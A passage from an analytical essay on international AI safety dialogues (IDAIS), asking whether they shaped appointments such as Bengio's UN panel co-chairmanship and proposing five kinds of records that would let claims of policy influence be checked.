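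Of the four, Bengio has the clearest sequence of dialogue followed by appointment. The Ditchley meeting ended on 20 October 2023, and on 2 November the British government announced that he would lead the International AI Safety Report. The UN General Assembly appointed him to its new scientific panel on 12 February 2026, and on 3 March the panel's members elected him and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chairs. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, dates the panel's first report to 1 July.

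Thirteen days is very little time for a meeting to lead to an appointment. Britain would already have been considering candidates, and Bengio was an obvious one because he had won the Turing Award and warned publicly about AI. The UN calls him the world's most cited computer scientist. He would probably have been on both shortlists without going to Ditchley.

It is more plausible that he took ideas from IDAIS into the posts, but the posts limit how he can use them. The Safety Report doesn't recommend policies, and the UN panel may not prescribe them either. He could more easily carry over IDAIS's emphasis than its proposals, since a chair can influence which risks come first and how urgent they sound.

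Scientists at the latest IDAIS meeting, held in London in April 2026, predicted that within a year non-state actors with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had at the time (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). Bengio signed their statement ten weeks before the UN panel published its first report. The deadline makes this prediction easier to trace than a general warning about cyberattacks. If the panel's report gave the same deadline, Bengio would most likely have brought it there, unless both texts cited the same published research.

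Any idea that got into the panel's report would have reached governments quickly. The UN announced that over 30 panel members would attend its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July.

### The comparison nobody has made

Governments appoint prominent scientists whether or not they attend dialogues. Bernhard Schölkopf, a German machine learning researcher, has advised on the Safety Report and sits on the UN panel, but he signed none of the IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on testing for dangerous capabilities and later took a senior post at the British safety institute, also signed none. A list of participants who received official posts leaves such people out, so it cannot show how much attendance helped.

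Suppose 6 of 30 dialogue participants later received an official or advisory post, compared with 5 of 30 scientists who did not take part but had similar citation records, seniority, nationality and earlier government work. The rates are 20% and about 17%, a gap of roughly 3 points.

With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce that gap. The usual 95% margin for a difference between two proportions is

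1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 30 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 30) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with anything from attendance costing people 16 points to attendance gaining them 23. One more appointment among the non-participants would remove the gap completely. To bring the margin down to 3 points, the researcher would need roughly 1,300 people in each group, and only 58 people signed an IDAIS statement between 2023 and 2025. With 30 in each group, 12 of the participants would have to receive posts before the gap exceeded its margin.

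The result also depends on the comparison group. If the researcher compared the participants with ordinary professors, perhaps 1 of 30 professors would have received a post, and the gap would grow to 17 percentage points, mostly because the organisers had invited people who were already more likely to receive posts.

Attending a dialogue could hurt a scientist's chances of an official or advisory post. Founders Pledge warns that people may come to see a dialogue as an influence operation, or its subject as a foreign idea. A ministry that took this view might pass over a scientist because she had signed a statement with its rivals. Participants would then be appointed less often than similar colleagues, though an organiser's list of successes would still look impressive.

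The UN panel provides the closest thing to real data. It drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, and the General Assembly appointed 40 people, or about 1.5%. The UN's *Panel Members* lists only one of the 58 IDAIS signatories, Bengio, or about 1.7%. The two rates are not comparable, because many signatories may never have applied. If only five did, their success rate was 20%.

The panel's limit of two members per nationality complicates the comparison, because at most two Chinese signatories could have won seats, however many applied. Neither of the two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, is a signatory. The selectors also had to balance gender and region and consider member states' nominations, which left less room to choose scientists by reputation.

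The UN could settle much of this because it knows who applied. A researcher with the full list could compare applicants who had attended a dialogue with similar applicants from the same country who had not. The comparison would cover only one panel with 40 seats, but it would include unsuccessful applicants.

### Conflicts of interest and a small network

Someone who has signed a statement calling for new rules may not be the ideal judge of the evidence for them. Bengio is the obvious example. He has asked governments for red lines and audits, and he also chairs two reviews of the science behind such requests. A sceptic could fairly worry that the reviews will overstate the evidence for the risks.

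There are good replies to this. His views are public, so readers can allow for them, and it would be hard to find an expert on AI risk with no opinion about what to do. He also doesn't write alone. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 report, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the UN panel has 39 other members. The UN requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. It is unclear whether signing a dialogue's statement counts as such an interest.

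Governments have so far worried more about members' ties to states. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, Ukraine abstained and objected to Russia's nominee, partly because of his management role at a large state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. The United States voted against the appointments, arguing that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

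Company ties may matter more than either. The panel includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. These companies stand to gain or lose from regulation in a way that a professor who attended a three-day dialogue in Venice does not. The UN's defence is that the panel cannot make rules. That lowers the stakes, but a government that wants to regulate will probably cite the panel.

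Network influence is harder to deal with because it can cause trouble even when nobody has a private interest. Founders Pledge acknowledges that dialogues may raise one group of experts above the rest of the field and promote only its loudest voices. The Singapore committee, which includes at least eight IDAIS signatories, shows how this can happen. Mila, the co-chair's institute, reports that several members of its community also contributed to the UN panel's first report. Officials who consult Singapore, the Safety Report and the UN may therefore hear from some of the same people three times.

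Founders Pledge recommends that funders support people with varied views unless they have high confidence in a particular community. That exception is broad, since funders usually have confidence in the people they fund. Defenders can also argue that the circle is small because few senior scientists study these risks, and that excluding its members would leave the reviews with less expertise. Open applications are a more convincing safeguard. The UN panel chosen through them has one IDAIS signatory among its 40 members, though that signatory became co-chair.

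People who study the dialogues' influence often belong to the network themselves. The Carnegie Endowment's website lists the report by Bengio and colleagues under the name of Scott Singer, whose biography there says he convenes Track II dialogues. He also led the Carnegie study of China's counterpart to the safety institutes. His role gives him an interest in finding that dialogues work, but also access that outsiders lack. His study's main conclusion, that Beijing chiefly wanted to take part in global discussions, is not what a promoter of dialogues would have hoped to find.

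Former officials also face a legal question, because the Logan Act, an American law of 1799, makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime. Founders Pledge therefore advises organisers to state clearly that they do not represent their government and to keep it informed of what they do. Following this advice protects participants like Kahl, but it also means that officials in Washington may learn of an idea from the organisers' routine reports, independently of any participant's career.

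## Keeping records that let influence be checked

Historians who want to test the claims about Lima or the Beijing red lines will have to wait for governments to open their files. Organisers and funders can act sooner, because much of the missing evidence concerns their own meetings. They can find out what delegates thought beforehand, whom the delegates briefed afterwards and which proposals failed. If they record this at the time, other people can check their claims of influence later.

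### What funders look for now

Founders Pledge treats policymaking as a porous system through which ideas and people move. A delegate might come home with an idea and mention it to a former colleague, who puts it in a memo for a decision-maker. Or the delegate might take a government job and bring the idea along. Founders Pledge lists seven ways this could reduce risk. Each would leave different evidence, which a funder could ask organisers to collect.

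| How a dialogue may help | What a funder could ask organisers to record |
|---|---|
| Rivals exchange information and come to trust each other | What each side believed about the other before and after |
| Experts solve technical problems for busy diplomats | Technical papers, and when officials received them |
| Governments gain a pool of experts to hire | Later appointments, compared with those of similar people who stayed away |
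| Unofficial talks lead to official ones or support them | Proposed agendas, to compare with the official agenda |
| Contact survives a change of government | Meetings held while official talks were suspended |
| Officials notice a danger they had neglected | Officials' stated priorities before and after a briefing |
| Messages get through in a crisis | When each message arrived and who passed it on |

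Christian Ruhl, who wrote the account, thinks drawing officials' attention to a neglected danger is the strongest of the seven. One dialogue can reach several governments at once, and a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. But drawing attention may also be the hardest of the seven to check, because a startling new AI model gets the attention of several governments at once too.

Ruhl says he has only partly validated the seven ideas. He cites a statistical estimate by Tobias Böhmelt, who studied mediation in conflicts, that official efforts were about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial ones accompanied them. Ruhl calls this weak evidence, since people may start unofficial talks mainly in conflicts that were already easier to settle.

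Founders Pledge advises funders to find out, before making a grant, whether the organisers can attract influential people and have a plan for taking ideas to officials. These checks show whether a dialogue could influence policy, but not whether it did. The organisers of the AI dialogues mostly publish the number of meetings, the names of signatories and the statements themselves, which don't show whether a dialogue changed policy either.

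### Evaluations of other dialogues

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, published a review of a dialogue it had helped run between influential Americans and Iranians. The participants met 14 times between 2002 and 2008, mostly in Stockholm, although their governments had no diplomatic relations. *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)* (Slim, 2010) draws on all the meeting reports and on 11 interviews with participants, former American officials and experts on U.S.-Iran relations.

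Slim thought it difficult to show that a dialogue caused a policy decision, so she judged this one against its organisers' objectives. The organisers wanted to open a channel, build trust, learn about each other's societies, generate practical ideas and pass them on to decision makers. There is good evidence that they did much of this. The Iranians were at first reluctant to write anything down, but in January 2004 one of them proposed a joint paper, and the two teams approved a text in August 2005. Senior State Department officials discussed it with the American participants on 1 September.

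None of those objectives was a change in policy, so the dialogue could have met them all without influencing either government. In the review's most interesting claim of influence, an American participant recalled that the US administration had expected the Iranian regime to collapse, and that the team convinced key officials it would last. A note of what those officials believed in 2002 would help to test this, but they could have changed their minds because the regime was still there several years later.

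Slim's appendix gives the dates of the meetings, roundtables and publications, and of one trip to Iran. It doesn't list the American team's regular briefings to officials, whose dates would matter most to a claim of influence.

The review is more useful on what went wrong. After Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidency in 2005, the Iranian participants lost much of their access to decision makers, but the group kept meeting until 2008. Slim concluded that funders should keep asking whether participants still have access and whether ideas still reach officials. She advised the Fund, which also took part in the dialogue, and she acknowledged that a funder that takes part may find it hard to leave.

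Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, studied unofficial talks about the wars in Yemen and Syria. They interviewed 31 people, including organisers, funders, participants and people involved in the official talks, and then discussed their findings with 25 people in two workshops. They concluded that attempts to transfer ideas to the official negotiations had largely failed, mainly because those negotiations had stalled.

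Few of the success stories came with details. One Syrian belonged to a group of experts that met twice and sent its conclusions to the UN envoy, who passed them to both delegations. The participant guessed that the government had "binned" them but did not know. UN Women, which commissioned the study, supports several of these initiatives, so the unflattering result is more credible than praise would have been.

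Several interviewees doubted that anyone could trace the transfer of ideas, because each one goes through so many versions. One organisation monitored how often the UN envoy referred to its work in Security Council briefings. This takes little effort and gives exact dates, but it measures acknowledgement more than influence. In 2021 the envoy for Syria mentioned his Women's Advisory Board in every briefing, while critics complained that the board had little influence on the process.

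Paffenholz and Hashem also designed a form for organisers. It lists 17 things that a dialogue might transfer, from policy ideas to a draft constitution, along with 11 kinds of recipient and 36 routes. Organisers mark what they planned and what they achieved. Comparing the two would reveal failures, which organisers seldom publicise. But the form has no column for evidence, so a reader would have to trust the organisers' account of what they achieved.

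Dalia Dassa Kaye, who studied Middle East dialogues for the RAND Corporation, thought their main effect was on people. Founders Pledge quotes her conclusion that they had created "a vast network of influential policy elites" who were more receptive to cooperation. If she is right, an evaluator who looks only at official texts will miss the dialogues' main effect. To check whether the dialogues had simply attracted people who already favoured cooperation, the evaluator would need to know what participants thought beforehand and what similar people who never attended thought.

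Timing can also make a dialogue look worse than it was. Carson (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, examined two projects on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and found their success hard to judge because no official negotiations were taking place while they ran. The AI dialogues had a similar problem after the Geneva talks of May 2024, since no second round took place under Biden. An organiser who records that a proposal failed should therefore also record whether any official process could have taken it up.

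### Five records worth keeping

Suppose a dialogue meets in March and proposes a rule for the new US–China incident channel. Under the rule, if an AI agent in one country copies itself to a computer in the other, the first government must warn the second within 24 hours. In October the two governments publish the same rule, and the organisers say it came from their dialogue. Five kinds of record would help test their claim.

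Before the meeting, each participant could write down their own ideas about incident alerts and what they believe their government's position is. If nobody mentions a 24-hour rule, it probably took shape at the meeting. If an American writes that the State Department is already considering one, the rule did not originate in the dialogue, though the dialogue may still have introduced it to the Chinese side. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged memos before their early rounds, so this is a realistic request.

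After the meeting, the organisers could write down which official texts they expect to change, in what way and by when. Without such predictions, they can search for a match afterwards and will often find one. Suppose the dialogue made 20 proposals, and each had a 5% chance of turning up in an official text within a year by coincidence. If the coincidences are independent, the chance that at least one turns up is

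1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The chance for any single proposal named in advance is only 5%. A correct prediction can still mislead, because former officials may know what their governments are planning. The organisers should therefore also make predictions about proposals that they do not intend to raise with officials.

A dated log of briefings would show who met which office, what paper they handed over and how the officials responded. The dates allow a hoop test, which a claim of influence must pass to remain plausible. If the scientists first briefed the drafting office in September, but the rule was already in a July draft, the briefing cannot have been the source of the rule.

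Such a log would also have helped researchers test a claim about the summer of 2020, when parts of China's military apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials had raised this fear through unofficial dialogues, that the message reached the Pentagon, and that American leaders then called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. The account rests on one unnamed person's memory. If the American institutions had recorded when they received the message and whom they told, a researcher could check whether it arrived before the call.

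The fourth record is interviews with officials, which an evaluator would conduct within a few months and keep sealed for an agreed number of years. The evaluator should ask where the 24 hours came from before mentioning the dialogue, since a polite official may agree with any suggestion. It would also help to ask what the previous draft contained. If the figure was 72 hours, the dialogue may have changed the number, but a rule would have existed without the dialogue.

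Finally, the organisers could keep a list of every proposal, including those that no government adopted. Suppose that the governments adopted three of the four proposals on which the scientists had briefed officials, and one of the other 16. The briefings may have worked, or the scientists may have chosen to brief officials on the proposals most likely to succeed. To tell which, organisers with more good proposals than time for briefings could draw lots to decide which ones to present. They may not want to leave a promising idea to chance, and one dialogue would produce too few cases to show much, but several dialogues that did this could pool their results.

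The next table shows how much each record might change the probability that the rule came from the dialogue. Each row starts from 20%, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Record | Entry that would support the claim | Probability if the claim is true | If it is false | Claim if the entry is there | Claim if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos before the meeting | Nobody mentions the rule | 0.80 | 0.50 | 29% | 9% |
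| Written predictions | The organisers named the rule as likely to be adopted | 0.50 | 0.30 | 29% | 15% |
| Log of briefings | Scientists briefed the drafters before the rule entered a draft | 0.90 | 0.40 | 36% | 4% |
| Sealed interviews | An official says that the rule came from the scientists | 0.40 | 0.04 | 71% | 14% |
| List of all proposals | Officials adopted more of the proposals on which they were briefed | 0.70 | 0.40 | 30% | 11% |

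Organisers could keep every record except the interviews without help from officials. If these four records all supported the claim and were independent of each other, they would raise its probability from 20% to about 72%. The real figure would be lower, because the log and the list of proposals both depend on who briefed whom. If all four counted against the claim, its probability would fall below 1%. Organisers who keep these records therefore risk their own reputation, which is one reason to believe those who keep them and still claim success.

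### Candour, denial and fundraising

Confidentiality is the most serious objection to keeping records, because people speak freely at these meetings only if they trust that their words will not harm them later. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers to keep confidential who said what, and to consider hiding who attends. The danger can be physical. In Yemen and Syria, participants, especially women, have faced threats and reprisals, and one person told Paffenholz and Hashem that monitoring must not put anyone in danger. A Chinese scientist who criticised official policy over dinner could also get into trouble if an evaluator recorded the remark.

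Most of the five records don't need to include private conversations. The predictions, the log and the list of proposals cover what the organisers expected and what was shared outside the meetings. The memos are more sensitive, but each delegation could summarise its members' views without naming them. Governments would learn little from a leaked log of briefings, since each side already expects the other's delegates to report home. The leak would do more damage if a politician used it to portray the participants as agents of a foreign power.

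Delayed release would reduce that danger. Organisers could deposit the records with a university library, to be opened after, say, ten years or once the participants agree. To prove that nobody has rewritten the records in the meantime, they could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anybody changed a word. Guest and colleagues also suggest publishing a summary after a dialogue if participants are willing, and this could be released immediately.

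Delaying the release of records has drawbacks. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant needs an answer in two years, not ten. Some participants may still be at risk when the seal expires, particularly if they still live under the same government, and a court might order the records opened early. The most sensitive memos may have to stay closed for a participant's lifetime, or never be written. The record would be weaker without them, but it would still include the log and the predictions.

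Officials may also deny outside influence because they want credit for their own work or don't want to appear to follow foreigners. The sealed interview is meant to help with this. In the table, 40% of officials who had taken the rule from the scientists would admit it. If they expected the interview to appear in a newspaper the next week, perhaps only 10% would. An official's failure to credit the scientists would then lower the probability of the claim only from 20% to 19%, so the interview would be almost useless unless the official did credit them.

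Sealing is likely to work better in Washington than in Beijing, where an official might need permission to talk to a foreign evaluator. A Chinese institution could do the interviews there, but outsiders would struggle to know how freely people had spoken. Readers of the record would then learn more about how the American government used the dialogue than about how the Chinese government did. This is a serious gap, because the biggest claims, including the one about Lima, are about changes in Beijing.

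Organisers have the opposite temptation, since they need funding and so have good reason to claim influence. They could write vague predictions that almost any policy would fulfil, or leave an embarrassing briefing out of the log. An independent evaluator could make this harder by rejecting vague predictions when the organisers submit them and by comparing the log with participants' diaries. Someone other than the organisers should choose the evaluator, whose fee should not depend on the result. Because the field is so small, it may be wise to hire a historian or an auditor who has never attended a dialogue.

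The cost would be modest. Five percent of a $200,000 session's budget would be $10,000, or $100,000 over ten sessions. Several funders could also share one evaluator across their dialogues. Founders Pledge reports that dialogues coordinate very little, and many of the same people attend more than one. A shared evaluator could see whether officials had heard the 24-hour rule from one group or from three, which no organiser could tell alone.

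Even an honest evaluation could do harm if funders used it to reward organisers for getting proposals adopted. Organisers would then propose things that governments were already planning, and would score well without having influenced policy. One person interviewed by Paffenholz and Hashem asked what might be lost if everyone expected transfer all the time. A dialogue that keeps a channel open through several bad years may be worth funding even if no official text ever borrows from it. Funders could avoid some of this harm by making grants depend on whether organisers keep complete records, not on how many proposals governments adopt. This would be one answer to Founders Pledge's question of how funders can commit money for several years and still hold organisers to account.
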